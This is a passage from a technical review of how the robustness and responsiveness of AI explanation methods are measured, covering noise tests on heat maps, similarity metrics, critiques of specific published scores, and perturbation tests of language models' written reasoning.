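The effect on the prediction is also an imperfect scale because a model can switch from one piece of evidence to another without changing its output, as the max(a, b) example showed. Setting the noise levels by this effect also requires a separate search for every input. It is simpler to set the levels by strength, record the predictions, and plot the similarity against both the strength and the effect on the prediction.

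Recording the predictions also helps distinguish fragile explanations from fragile models. Văduva and colleagues checked whether customers with more stable explanations also had more stable predictions. For random forests, the rank correlation between the two was 0.72, so much of the apparent stability of the explanations reflected the stability of the model. For three kinds of boosted trees, the correlation was between 0.33 and 0.44.

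### Measuring how much an explanation has changed

Let a_i be the importance of feature i before the noise and b_i its importance afterwards, with n features in all. The common measures are:

- **L1 distance:** Σ |a_i − b_i|, the total change.
- **L2 distance:** √Σ (a_i − b_i)², the Euclidean distance, which gives more weight to large changes.
- **Spearman rank correlation:** 1 − 6 Σ r_i² / (n(n² − 1)), where r_i is the number of places that feature i has moved in the ranking. It is 1 if the order stays the same and −1 if it reverses.
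- **Top-k overlap:** |A_k ∩ B_k| / k, the share of the k most important features that stay in the top k.
- **Structural similarity (SSIM):** the covariance factor given earlier, (2σ_ab + C₂) / (σ_a² + σ_b² + C₂), times a matching factor for average brightness μ, (2μ_a μ_b + C₁) / (μ_a² + μ_b² + C₁), averaged over all patches.
- **Rank-biased overlap (RBO):** (1 − p) Σ p^(d−1) |A_d ∩ B_d| / d, summed over every depth d = 1, 2, 3 and so on.

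RBO compares the top feature, then the top two, then the top three, and so on, and takes a weighted average in which each step counts p times as much as the one before. Sarkar and colleagues set p to 0.9, so the first ten ranks account for about 86% of the result. They divide each photograph into patches of similar pixels, average the heat map within each patch and rank the patches rather than single pixels.

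These measures can disagree about which of two explanations has changed more. Suppose a heat map rates five regions, A to E, at 0.50, 0.45, 0.40, 0.10 and 0.05. One kind of noise lowers the ratings to 0.30, 0.25, 0.20, 0.05 and 0.02, which dims every region but keeps their order the same. Another kind changes the original ratings to 0.40, 0.45, 0.50, 0.10 and 0.05, which swaps A and C in the order.

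| Measure | All regions dimmer | A and C swapped |
|---|---|---|
| L1 distance | 0.68 | 0.20 |
| L2 distance | 0.35 | 0.14 |
| Rank correlation | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Top-2 overlap | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| RBO (p = 0.9) | 1.00 | 0.86 |

By distance, the dimmer map has changed more. By rank, it has not changed at all.

Sarkar and colleagues found the same conflict in real heat maps. In one example, the map changed visibly and its patches changed order. RBO was low, but the normalised L1 distance did not reflect the change. In another, the map hardly changed and RBO stayed high, but the L1 distance changed significantly. They take this as a reason to prefer RBO.

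Part of the conflict may come from how they normalised the distance. Their formula divides the change in the explanation by the change in the input, as the Lipschitz estimate does. If the noise doubles and the explanation changes by 60% more, the ratio falls by a fifth, even though the explanation has changed more. On a graded test, this ratio can therefore improve as the heat map gets worse, a fault the undivided distance would not have.

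Ranks have weaknesses too. A swap between regions rated 0.401 and 0.400 counts the same as a swap between regions rated 0.9 and 0.1. Ranks also don't capture dimming, which can correctly reflect a lower score in a method like Integrated Gradients.

### Scaling, and the similarity of unrelated explanations

Whether dimming counts as a change depends on how researchers scale the maps before comparing them. If they divide each map in the five-region example by its total, the L1 distance becomes 0.07 for the dimmer map and 0.13 for the swapped one. This reverses the order of the two distances, so L1 now agrees with the rank measures.

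Scale also affects comparisons between models. Văduva and colleagues converted the Lipschitz estimate to a score from 0 to 1, with 1 the most stable. Random forests scored 0.839 and XGBoost 0.159, although their CIES scores were much closer, at 0.927 and 0.848. Văduva and colleagues attribute the gap to a few unimportant features in the boosted models that have very unstable attributions. The gap may also come from a difference in units. By default, the SHAP software for decision trees measures contributions to a random forest in probabilities and contributions to XGBoost in log-odds, which cover a much wider range. If the team kept those defaults, XGBoost's attributions would change more in absolute terms even if they were equally stable. CIES avoids this because it divides the change by the size of the explanation.

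Some kinds of scaling discard nearly all the information in an explanation. Kantz and colleagues set the smallest attribution in each explanation to 0 and the largest to 1, then scored each explanation by its squared distance from the true effects, which they knew because they had generated the data. Because their toy problem had only two features, scaling turned every explanation into (0, 1) or (1, 0), and the score became the share of cases in which the method ranked the two features correctly.

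The team also measured how a useless explanation would score. When the model received random data, every explanation method scored about 0.5 to 0.6, as expected from guessing the order of two features. A reader who assumed a baseline of 0 would have mistaken 0.55 for moderate success.

RBO has a similar floor, and it depends on the number of patches. If m patches are in random order both times, and the lists count as identical beyond the last patch, the expected score is

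(1 − p^m) / (m(1 − p)).

With p = 0.9, the expected RBO between two random rankings is 0.82 for 5 patches, 0.44 for 20 and 0.10 for 100. The swapped map's RBO of 0.86 in the five-region example is only about a fifth of the way from the random level to a perfect score. An image that divides into few patches will therefore appear to have a more robust explanation.

The overlap between sets of concepts also has a floor, because unrelated images share some concepts by chance. If each image activates a random tenth of the concepts, the expected overlap between two unrelated images is about 0.05, and if each activates a random half, it is about 0.33. Concepts that are active in almost every image raise the floor further.

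Formulas for random maps only give a rough idea, because real heat maps are not random. Many photographs have their subject in the middle, for instance, so maps of unrelated photographs often resemble each other. It is better to measure the floor directly, by comparing each explanation with explanations of other images. Researchers can then rescale the result:

(similarity − floor) / (similarity at level zero − floor).

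The score is 1 when the noise has had no effect and 0 when the explanation is no closer to the original explanation than to that of an unrelated input. It also reduces the advantage that very noisy maps had in the weight randomisation tests, because those maps have low similarity even at noise level zero.

### Natural and adversarial noise in medical images

In one of the broadest tests of this kind, *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues evaluated ten explanation methods on eight networks that classify photographs of skin lesions, retinal scans and chest X-rays. They tested each method against three kinds of natural damage to the images (reduced contrast, JPEG compression and speckle noise) and against an attack.

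The attack starts from the original image and takes up to 100 small steps. Each step lowers the attributions of the pixels that the original explanation rated highest, with a penalty for disturbing the prediction. No pixel may change by more than 2/255 of the brightness range, and the attack keeps only images that retain their predicted class. The team ran it on 100 images for each method.

These are the results for two of the methods on ResNet-50, a common image network, with the skin lesion images. Grad-CAM++ is a variant of Grad-CAM.

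| Noise | Network accuracy | Grad-CAM++ SSIM | Grad-CAM++ L2 | SmoothGrad SSIM | SmoothGrad L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 0.91 | 0.53 | 50.05 | 0.62 | 9.49 |
| Reduced contrast | 0.90 | 0.95 | 9.28 | 0.62 | 9.54 |
| JPEG compression | 0.77 | 0.78 | 25.88 | 0.61 | 9.59 |
| Speckle noise | 0.73 | 0.78 | 25.33 | 0.61 | 9.60 |

As expected, the Grad-CAM++ maps changed very little under altered contrast, more under compression and speckle noise, and most under the attack, even though the attack changed none of the predictions. Testing only natural noise would have made the method look much safer than it is.

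Repetto and colleagues rate SmoothGrad the most robust method for this type of network. But its figures are nearly identical in all four rows, and a mild loss of contrast should do less damage than speckle noise that lowers the network's accuracy by 18 points. Most of the difference plausibly comes from SmoothGrad itself, which adds new random noise each time it runs. Two runs on the same clean image might also have an SSIM of about 0.62. If so, SmoothGrad is even more robust to these changes than the table suggests, and a test at level zero would have shown this.

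Under speckle noise, Grad-CAM++ scores better on SSIM and SmoothGrad scores better on L2. Much of the L2 gap could come from the size of the area each method highlights. If two maps each highlight 100 pixels at full strength, the L2 distance between them is at most √200, or about 14. With 10,000 pixels each, the distance can reach about 141. Class activation maps cover broad regions, so the distance between two of them can be much larger than between two maps of scattered dots.

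The team also introduced a measure that tolerates small shifts in position. They average each map over 3×3-pixel squares and rescale it to add up to 1. The score is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. Under attack, plain gradient maps scored 0.75 on this measure, close to SmoothGrad's 0.78, but only 0.29 on SSIM. The team concludes that gradient maps often keep their overall structure.

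That conclusion requires comparing the score with what two unrelated maps would get. If every pixel in both maps were a random number between 0 and 1, they would score about 0.99, because averaging makes both nearly uniform. Unrelated gradient maps would score lower because they are less uniform, but a score of 0.75 does not establish that the important regions stayed in place.

The averages for natural noise also combine images whose predictions changed with images whose predictions stayed the same. When speckle noise lowers accuracy from 0.91 to 0.73, at least 18% of the predictions must have changed. A changed explanation may be correct for those images, but here it counts as a failure of robustness.

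The team ran a graded test of the attack on two explanation methods, with budgets from 1/255 to 16/255. The explanations moved further from the originals as the budget grew. Because the attack preserves the prediction at every budget, the test measures only robustness.

### Noise unlike the training data

Testing responsiveness requires noise strong enough to change the prediction, and such noise often produces inputs unlike anything in the training data. The network's training did not determine what it should do with a picture covered in static, so its output there is a side effect of weights it learned for other purposes. As with an image of pure noise, even a correct explanation of that output may not help much in understanding normal use.

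In the text study, for example, replacing words with an unknown-word token, or letters with digits, made classifiers trained to detect hate speech on Twitter less uncertain, even though the text had become harder to read. The team suggests that the models may have learned to treat strange spelling as a sign of one class, because people disguise offensive words with digits. However, the attributions did not highlight the altered words, which counts against this idea. Whatever the cause, a test at that noise level examines an oddity of the model, not its usual way of processing a sentence.

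The objection is weaker at low noise levels, so it casts more doubt on responsiveness results than on robustness results. It is also weaker when the noise occurs in normal use, such as speckle in a scan or typos in a message. But realistic noise is often too mild to overturn many predictions, which leaves few cases for testing responsiveness.

Tests that remove parts of an image have the same problem. Insertion and deletion tests restore or remove the pixels that an explanation rates highest and record how the model's score changes. They usually remove a pixel by setting it to zero. In *Faithfulness Under the Distribution*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) instead reconstruct the missing region with a diffusion model, a type of image generator that learns to turn random noise into pictures, so that the whole image still resembles the training data. Their assessments of attribution methods differ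 significantly from those of earlier tests, and they consider their own more reliable.

Researchers could build a graded test in the same way, by replacing 5% of the picture, then 10%, then 20%. Every image in the series would look like a photograph, and a large enough replacement could still change the prediction.

A good generator may undermine the test by restoring the evidence that researchers removed. Suppose a classifier recognises dogs by their faces, and a correct heat map highlights the face. If researchers remove the face but leave the body, the generator will probably draw another dog's face. The classifier's score will hardly change, so the correct heat map will look wrong. Removing the whole dog avoids this problem, but then the test can't show whether the face or the body mattered.

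The test also depends on what the generator has learned. A generator trained mostly on healthy skin might fill a gap in a rare lesion with healthy skin, or with a common lesion that the classifier treats quite differently. Different random fills can also give different answers, so each level needs many fills. The disagreement with older tests confirms that the choice of replacement matters, but without known correct explanations it can't show which set of judgements is right.

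A generator also cannot replace noise tests for every purpose. A clinic whose scanner produces speckled images needs to know how the explanations behave on those images, but a diffusion model would supply clean ones.

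## A single score for both properties: the class activation map study

A graded noise test gives at least two numbers at each noise level, one for how similar the explanations are when the prediction stays the same and one for how similar they are when it changes. People choosing an explanation method would rather have a single number. Sarkar and colleagues proposed one for class activation maps and used it to rank six methods. The score is simple enough to check by hand, and a constant explainer does better on it than any real method in the study's main tables.

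### How the score works

The score applies to one explanation method, one network and one type of noise at a time:

1. Rank the segments of the image (patches of similar pixels) by their average heat.
2. Add noise to the image, compute a new heat map, and rank the same segments again.
3. Calculate the rank-biased overlap between the two rankings, which is 1 if they are identical and depends mostly on the hottest segments.
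4. Record whether the noise changed the predicted class.

Consistency is the median overlap among the images that kept their predicted class. Responsiveness is how well the overlap predicts whether the class changed. Sarkar and colleagues measure this with the AUC, or area under the ROC curve, a standard score for yes-or-no predictions. To calculate it, pair every image that kept its class with every image that lost it. The AUC is the share of pairs in which the image that kept its class has the higher overlap, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is chance. The final score is

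robustness = consistency × responsiveness.

Suppose three images keep their class and have overlaps of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, while three others change class and have overlaps of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4. The median for the unchanged images is 0.8. Of the nine pairs with one image from each group, one is in the wrong order (0.6 against 0.7), so the AUC is 8/9. The score is 0.8 × 8/9, or 0.71.

A random explainer scores poorly, as it should. With about 120 segments, the number the team requested from one of its segmentation programs, two random rankings have an expected overlap of about 0.08. With an AUC of 0.5, the score would be about 0.04.

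### The study and its results

The team tested six methods. One was Grad-CAM, which weights each channel of a late layer by its average gradient. The others compute the map differently:

- Grad-CAM++ uses a weighted average of the positive gradients only.
- HiResCAM multiplies the gradient by the channel's activity at each location, without averaging first.
- XGrad-CAM averages the gradient but gives more weight to places where the channel is active.
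- Ablation-CAM switches off one channel at a time and measures how far the class score falls.
- Eigen-CAM extracts the main pattern that the channels share and does not use the class score at all.

The networks were ResNet-50, VGG19, InceptionV3 and a vision transformer (ViT). Of the five datasets, one covered pets, one cats and dogs, and one skin lesions. The other two, ImageNet and Caltech, were general collections. Each dataset had 1,000 images. The team used seven types of ordinary noise, such as blur and JPEG compression, and counted adversarial attacks as an eighth. The four main tables contain 960 scores.

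These are the scores for ImageNet with Gaussian noise:

| Method | ResNet-50 | VGG19 | InceptionV3 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.419 | 0.426 | 0.428 | 0.468 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.374 | 0.379 | 0.382 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.344 | 0.351 | 0.351 | 0.368 |
| XGrad-CAM | 0.236 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.258 |
| Eigen-CAM | 0.215 | 0.218 | 0.222 | 0.236 |
| Ablation-CAM | 0.210 | 0.220 | 0.224 | 0.232 |

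Grad-CAM++ came first in all 160 combinations of network, dataset and noise. The type of noise barely affected the scores. With ResNet-50 on ImageNet, for example, Grad-CAM++ scored between 0.411 and 0.421 for all eight types, including the attacks.

These differences are hard to compare with chance variation. Each score has a margin, such as 0.419 ± 0.05, which some tables label as a variance. If 0.05 is a variance, the standard deviation is about 0.22, roughly five times Grad-CAM++'s lead over Grad-CAM. If 0.05 is a standard deviation, it is about the same size as that lead.

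The team also compared low, medium and high noise levels, using ResNet-50 and ImageNet. Eigen-CAM, which was near the bottom of the main tables, came first by a wide margin at the lowest level of ordinary noise:

| Noise and level | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ | Eigen-CAM | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, low | 0.390 | 0.435 | 0.650 | 0.365 |
| Gaussian, medium | 0.374 | 0.419 | 0.215 | 0.344 |
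| Gaussian, high | 0.374 | 0.419 | 0.215 | 0.344 |
| Attack, low | 0.364 | 0.411 | 0.211 | 0.332 |

Sarkar and colleagues explain this by noting that Eigen-CAM does not use the predicted class. Weak noise rarely changes the prediction, so the score depends mostly on consistency, and Eigen-CAM's maps are very consistent. Stronger noise changes more predictions, so the method's lack of responsiveness lowers its score. Attacks often change the prediction even at low strength, so Eigen-CAM scores poorly against them at every strength.

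The description of Eigen-CAM is believable without the scores. The method never uses the class score, and its maps did not change when researchers randomised the network in the brain-scan test. In the team's example pictures, Eigen-CAM's maps also hardly change when the predicted class does, while Grad-CAM's maps shift visibly. But the scores do not fit the explanation, because of how the formula works.

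### A constant explainer scores 0.5

A constant explainer gives the original and the noisy image the same map, so every overlap is 1 and so is the median. Every pair of images is a tie, which makes the AUC 0.5. The score is therefore 1 × 0.5, or 0.5. The highest of the 960 scores in the main tables is 0.481, for Grad-CAM++ on the vision transformer, so a useless method would have scored higher than every method in those tables.

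The cause is that an AUC of 0.5 means no responsiveness at all, but the formula gives half marks for it. Rescaling the AUC so that chance counts as zero would fix this:

adjusted score = consistency × (2 × AUC − 1).

The constant explainer now scores 0, and the six-image example scores 0.8 × 7/9, or 0.62. A negative score would mean that the map changes more when the class stays the same than when the class changes.

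When multiplied out, the adjusted score equals twice the original score minus the consistency. For ResNet-50 with Gaussian noise, this is 0.838 minus the consistency for Grad-CAM++ and 0.688 minus the consistency for HiResCAM. If Grad-CAM++ had a consistency of 0.8 and HiResCAM had 0.5, their adjusted scores would be 0.04 and 0.19, putting HiResCAM ahead. The adjusted formula could therefore change the published ranking, but readers can't check whether it does because the paper reports only the product, not its two factors.

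A score of 0.42 might come from a consistency of 0.84 and an AUC of 0.5, or from a consistency of 0.42 and a perfect AUC of 1. The first method would be very stable but completely unresponsive. The second would produce unstable maps, but they would change even more whenever the prediction changed.

A few overlaps in the paper's appendix, chosen to illustrate the measure, suggest the first possibility deserves attention. When the maps changed only slightly, the overlap was 0.779 for a cat-or-dog photograph and 0.855 for an ImageNet photograph. When the same maps changed significantly, the overlaps fell to 0.502 and 0.677. If Grad-CAM++ typically had an overlap of 0.8 on images that kept their class, its score of 0.419 would imply an AUC of 0.52, barely better than chance. Supporting the claim that Grad-CAM++ balances consistency and responsiveness requires the two figures separately.

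### When few predictions change

The AUC requires at least one image that changed class and one that did not. If the noise is too weak to change any prediction, there are no pairs to compare and the score is undefined.

This must have happened at the lowest level of motion blur, which leaves the picture unchanged. The network receives the same image twice, so no prediction can change, and all six methods should return the same map twice, with an overlap of 1. When consistency is 1, the score equals the AUC, and methods with identical overlaps must have the same AUC. All six methods should therefore have the same score, whatever the AUC is, but the table lists six different scores for this level, from 0.228 for Ablation-CAM to 0.640 for Eigen-CAM.

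When only a few predictions change, the AUC can be computed but is unreliable. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 images change class and that the overlap is unrelated to which images change. The AUC would have a standard error of about 0.09, so values from 0.32 to 0.68 could easily occur by chance. With 500 changes, the standard error would be about 0.02. The paper does not report how many predictions changed, so readers cannot tell which scores at the low levels are reliable.

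The same arithmetic rules out the team's explanation of Eigen-CAM's high scores. If Eigen-CAM does not respond to changes of class, its AUC should be about 0.5, and even perfect consistency would give it a score of about 0.5. A score of 0.650 requires an AUC of at least 0.65, and its highest score, 0.755 under low Poisson noise (which imitates the random arrival of light at a sensor), requires at least 0.755. By the paper's definition, AUCs this high would make Eigen-CAM fairly responsive.

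That is possible, because the AUC depends only on the order of the overlaps, not their size. If the overlap were 0.99 for every image that kept its class and 0.98 for every image that lost it, the AUC would be 1 and the score 0.99, although nobody could see a difference between the maps. Eigen-CAM's maps might change by tiny amounts that happen to correspond to changes in the prediction. But this would contradict the team's explanation, which relies on the method being insensitive to class.

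Perhaps the team used consistency alone as the score when no predictions changed. Grad-CAM's consistency under low noise would then be 0.390. It scored 0.374 under medium noise, so its AUC there would have to be at least 0.96, unless the stronger noise made its maps more consistent. The same calculation gives an AUC of at least 0.91 for every method except Eigen-CAM. Such near-perfect separation is implausible, especially for Ablation-CAM, which the team describes as poorly aligned with changes in the prediction.

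Eigen-CAM's drop to 0.215 is equally hard to explain. If its AUC was at least 0.5, its consistency was at most 0.43. That is lower than the 0.502 overlap for the map that the team presented as significantly changed, yet the team describes Eigen-CAM's maps as almost invariant. A consistency of 0.9 would fit that description, but it would require an AUC of 0.24, which would mean that Eigen-CAM's maps changed more when the class stayed the same than when it changed.

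An AUC that low would also be unusual because the team calculated it by training a classifier to predict class changes from the overlap. If small overlaps went with unchanged classes, the classifier would normally learn that reversed pattern and get an AUC above 0.5. This is also a flaw in the score, because a method whose maps change at exactly the wrong times can score well.

### Noise strength can imitate responsiveness

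Strong noise changes more predictions than weak noise, and it also changes heat maps more. If a study combines noise of different strengths, the overlap can predict class changes even when the map has no connection with the class.

Suppose a method's overlap depends only on noise strength, and is 0.9 for every image under weak noise and 0.5 for every image under strong noise. The class changes for 10 of 100 images under weak noise and for 90 of 100 under strong noise.

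| Images included | Consistency | AUC | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak noise only | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Strong noise only | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Both levels together | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.81 |

Within each noise level, the overlap is unrelated to whether an image changed class. When the levels are combined, most of the images that kept their class had weak noise and most of those that lost it had strong noise, so the AUC rises to 0.90. Rescaling the AUC would not remove this error, because the rescaled score would still be 0.72 for the combined images and 0 within each level.

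Sarkar and colleagues calculate responsiveness separately for each type of noise, which avoids part of the problem. Their ImageNet scores in the main ResNet-50 table match those for medium noise, so they may not have combined noise levels there. The adversarial category is more doubtful because it covers three attacks (FGSM, PGD and CW) that may differ greatly in how much they disturb the prediction and the map.

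Researchers can avoid the confound by pairing only images that had the same type and strength of noise. Even then, noise affects some images more than others. It might change both the predicted class and the heat map more easily for a dim photograph than for a bright one, and this would again look like responsiveness.

Comparing noisy copies of the same image is safer. If 20 copies of a cat photograph each get a different random draw of equally strong noise, the network might predict "cat" for 12 and "dog" for 8. That gives 96 pairs with different predictions but the same original image and noise strength. A high AUC would then be good evidence that the map changes with the prediction, but a low AUC would be weaker evidence of a fault, since a correct map can stay the same when the label changes.

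This would not take much computing time. By the team's timings, a new map and its comparison take about a quarter of a second on a workstation graphics card. Running six methods on twenty copies of each of 1,000 images would therefore take around eight hours for each type of noise.

### Three methods that should agree on ResNet-50

The ResNet-50 results also conflict with a mathematical proof. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) introduced HiResCAM because Grad-CAM can highlight places that a network did not use. But it also proved that the original CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give identical maps for one common network design when the maps come from the last convolutional layer. *Grad-CAM* (2016) had already proved that Grad-CAM matches the original CAM in these networks.

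In this design, the network averages each channel over the whole image and then applies one linear layer to the averages. *Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution* (2021) gives ResNet as an example. Suppose a channel has four locations and its average has a weight of 2 in the score for "cat". Raising the activity at any location by 1 raises the average by 0.25 and the score by 0.5, so the gradient is 0.5 at every location. Grad-CAM multiplies the whole channel by the average of the four gradients, while HiResCAM multiplies each location by its own gradient. Since both multiply every location by 0.5, they produce the same map.

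XGrad-CAM should give this map too. It gives active locations more weight when averaging the gradient, but the weighting has no effect when the gradient is the same at every location.

The three methods should therefore have had the same score on ResNet-50. Instead, on ImageNet with Gaussian noise, Grad-CAM scored 0.374, HiResCAM 0.344 and XGrad-CAM 0.236. The scores could differ if the maps came from an earlier layer, although the last convolutional layer is the usual choice. Otherwise, the software or the tables must contain an error.

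VGG19 has several layers after its last convolutional layer and does not average each channel first, so the methods can differ there. Yet the gaps between their scores are almost the same as on ResNet-50. Grad-CAM beat HiResCAM by 0.028 on VGG19 and 0.030 on ResNet-50, and it beat XGrad-CAM by 0.138 on both. Until someone explains why the gaps are so similar, the scores are poor evidence for choosing among these three methods on any network.

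### Repeated figures in the tables

The study appeared in the journal *Image and Vision Computing*. In the team's August 2025 preprint, several sets of figures repeat where separate experiments should have given different results.

The scores and margins at the medium and high levels are identical to three decimal places for all six methods and all seven types of ordinary noise, even though the two settings were far apart for some types, such as JPEG compression. The scores for adversarial attacks are the same at all three levels, although the highest setting for two of the attacks allows a change ten times as large as the lowest. Poisson noise also has scores for three levels, but the list of settings includes no strengths for it.

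These repetitions undermine the team's conclusions about how the methods behave as noise increases. The table compares at most two noise levels, low and one other. Grad-CAM++'s steady performance between medium and high noise cannot count as evidence of robustness, because every other method was just as steady.

The team also tested an adversarially trained ResNet-50. All 48 of its average scores are the same as the ordinary network's, and only the margins for adversarial attacks differ. Other researchers, including Dombrowski and colleagues on CIFAR-10, found that retraining a network could considerably change the robustness of its explanations, so exact agreement in 48 cases is hard to believe. Sarkar and colleagues conclude that heat maps remain sensitive to noise after adversarial training but are less vulnerable to attacks. The identical scores cannot support this or any other claim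 about the effect of training.

The team also applied the score to methods that use randomness, including SmoothGrad. In the table of results, SmoothGrad's scores match Grad-CAM's in 11 of 12 cases and differ by 0.001 in the other, although the two methods work very differently. The table's Eigen-CAM column contains the scores that the main table gives for XGrad-CAM. The team concluded that methods based on averaging or probability are more robust than Eigen-CAM and nearly as robust as Grad-CAM++, but for SmoothGrad, at least, no independent data support this conclusion.

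The test of different segmentation programs shows a similar pattern. The team replaced its usual program, QuickShift, with SLIC and recalculated the scores for six methods and eight types of noise. All 48 scores fell by exactly 0.001. A third program, Felzenszwalb, gave the same 32 scores as SLIC for four of the methods. Different segments produce different rankings, so some scores should have risen and others fallen. These figures are not convincing evidence for the team's conclusion that the choice of segmentation program hardly matters, though the conclusion may be true.

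The team also replaced rank-biased overlap with Kendall's and Spearman's rank correlations to check whether the order of the methods would change. The printed ranks contain errors. They put HiResCAM second and Grad-CAM third in all nine comparisons, although Grad-CAM scored higher in each. They also put Ablation-CAM above Eigen-CAM in the three comparisons based on overlap, although Eigen-CAM scored higher. The discussion of noise levels singles out Grad-CAM++ and HiResCAM for strong performance, although Grad-CAM did better than HiResCAM throughout.

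Correcting the ranks only slightly weakens the main finding of this test, that the three rankings agree closely. Sarkar and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 if the rankings are identical. They reported 0.97 for Gaussian blur, 1.0 for motion blur and 1.0 for attacks. Ranks recalculated from the printed scores give 0.94, 0.97 and 0.94 respectively.

But the scores are surprising because Kendall's correlation produced higher ones than Spearman's in all 18 cases. Kendall's is usually closer to zero for the same two rankings, so its scores should usually be lower.

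### Reporting the parts separately

In *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026) instead measure stability only for images that keep their predicted class, and they report what share of images do. They also object to relying on a single overall score, because two methods with similar scores can fail in different ways.

Their benchmark has three measures: structural similarity between the two maps, rank correlation, and the overlap between the 100 highest values in each map. It tests four methods on four networks with rotation, sideways shifts, brighter images, random noise and JPEG compression. These are the average results for ImageNet:

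| Method | Structural similarity | Rank correlation (rescaled) | Top-100 overlap | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.885 | 0.966 | 0.314 | 0.722 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.706 | 0.603 | 0.060 | 0.457 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.681 | 0.570 | 0.037 | 0.429 |
| LIME | 0.342 | 0.582 | 0.072 | 0.332 |

Grad-CAM was the most stable method for every combination of network and dataset. The separate columns show that its overall ranking of pixels stayed almost the same, while its hottest points moved considerably. That could be acceptable for identifying the broad region that mattered, but might not be for locating a tiny lesion.

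The rank correlation column has the same weakness as the AUC in Sarkar and colleagues' score, which is that chance-level results score above zero. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar add 1 to the correlation and halve the result, so unrelated maps score 0.5. They interpret LIME's score of 0.582 as a sign that its ranking of features is fairly well preserved, but that score corresponds to a correlation of only 0.16, which is only slightly better than chance.

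Across all networks and datasets, an average of 34.5% of images kept their class under random noise, but only 0.1% did after a sideways shift of 20 pixels. A study that ignored these changes would almost always have compared explanations of different predictions after the shift. Some of the changes reflect the unusual setup. For one dataset, the team gave each network a new final layer and did not train it.

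The published shares are also inconsistent. ImageNet's average across the five changes is 63.3%, but averaging the highest share reported for each change on any dataset gives at most 41%. The paper also reports that every test had at least 553 usable images, but a sideways shift left at most 0.6% of images usable, which is 240 images even in the largest dataset.

This benchmark tests only robustness. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar acknowledge that a method whose maps are identical but wrong would get a high score, and a constant explainer would get a perfect 1 on all three measures. A responsiveness test needs the images they set aside, those whose predictions changed. A study could keep both groups of images and report the consistency, the AUC and the number of changed predictions for each noise level. Readers could then recognise a constant explainer by its consistency of 1 and AUC of 0.5,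 whichever formula the researchers used to rank the methods.

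## Graded changes and the written explanations of language models

A language model can explain an answer in ordinary sentences, either by writing out its reasoning before it answers (a chain of thought) or by giving its reasons afterwards. Robustness and responsiveness are harder to test on text than on heat maps. A program can compare two heat maps by subtracting one from the other, but comparing the wording of two paragraphs is less reliable, because they can give the same reason in different words or differ by a single "not" and give opposite reasons.

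Most researchers therefore change the question or the written reasoning and check whether the answer changes. This tests the link between an explanation and the model's behaviour, rather than the similarity of two explanations. Some studies still compare explanations directly, but their results can be very hard to interpret.

### A nearly flat curve

In *RobustExplain*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested explanations of product recommendations. They gave a language model a customer's shopping history and a recommended item, and asked it to explain the recommendation. Then they altered the history in five ways: adding random items, shuffling the order, adding items from categories the customer rarely looked at, replacing items with ones from other categories, and deleting details such as ratings. They applied each alteration at five levels of severity and kept the recommended item the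 same.

The score is a weighted average of four similarities between the old and new explanations: word counts, keywords, shared phrases and length. Identical texts score 1. Four open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters averaged about 0.51. The scores from the mildest level to the most severe were 0.533, 0.532, 0.523, 0.517 and 0.524, a fall of only 1.7% overall.

Zhang and colleagues call this moderate robustness, but they also say that the explanations are highly responsive to the input. The curve supports neither reading, because they report no score for an unaltered history. A language model often words its explanation differently each time it runs, and explanations for unrelated customers may still share many words because they follow the same prompt. Without those two reference points, the published scores could mean almost anything. Here they are rescaled in the same way as for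 heat maps, using two invented pairs of reference points:

| Same history, run twice | Unrelated customers | Rescaled score, mildest level | Rescaled score, most severe level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.05 |

The explanations would be very robust with the reference points in the top row, but with those in the bottom row, even the mildest alteration would make the explanations differ almost as much as those for unrelated customers.

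Other results suggest that the score is insensitive. Replacing up to half of a customer's history should change a good explanation much more than adding one random item, but the scores were 0.528 and 0.538. The explanations may also have been stable because they were mostly about the recommended item, which never changed, rather than the customer.

The explanations depended partly on the customer. In one example, the original explanation for a smartphone mentioned "your consistent interest in mobile devices and electronics accessories". After the team added books and household goods to the customer's history, the new explanation mentioned browsing across various product categories. That change correctly reflects the new history, but the score counts it as a loss of robustness.

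The severity levels are also uneven across customers. The most severe level of random noise adds five items, which is a 50% increase for a customer with ten purchases or clicks but only a 10% increase for a customer with 50.

### Altering the reasoning instead

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced the practice of perturbing a model's reasoning steps. In one test, the team put a mistake into one sentence of the reasoning, had the model write the rest again, and asked for the final answer. In one question, 30% of a population owned a television, and 24% of those owners had at least four. The model correctly multiplied the two to get 7.2%. When the team changed 24% to 20% in the reasoning, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67% instead of its original answer.

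The model relied on its written reasoning much more on some tasks than on others. Averaged over the position of the mistake in that reasoning, the answer changed about 52% of the time on algebra problems and 7% of the time on easy science questions. The model could answer 96% of the science questions correctly without any reasoning, so it had little need to follow what it had written.

The team also reworded the reasoning without changing its meaning, and the model's accuracy stayed about the same. Rewording is a minor change and introducing a mistake is usually meant to be disruptive, so the two tests resemble the lowest and highest noise levels in a graded test on images. But a mistake in the reasoning may not matter to the answer, and one cannot tell whether it does by counting the altered sentences.

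### Strength judged by meaning

Le, Kurniawan and Lau (2026), in *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength*, measure how far an alteration should move a reader towards a different answer. They use multiple-choice questions and a scale from 0 to 3:

| Strength | Effect of the alteration |
|---|---|
| 0 | Keeps the meaning, or changes nothing that the reasoning depends on |
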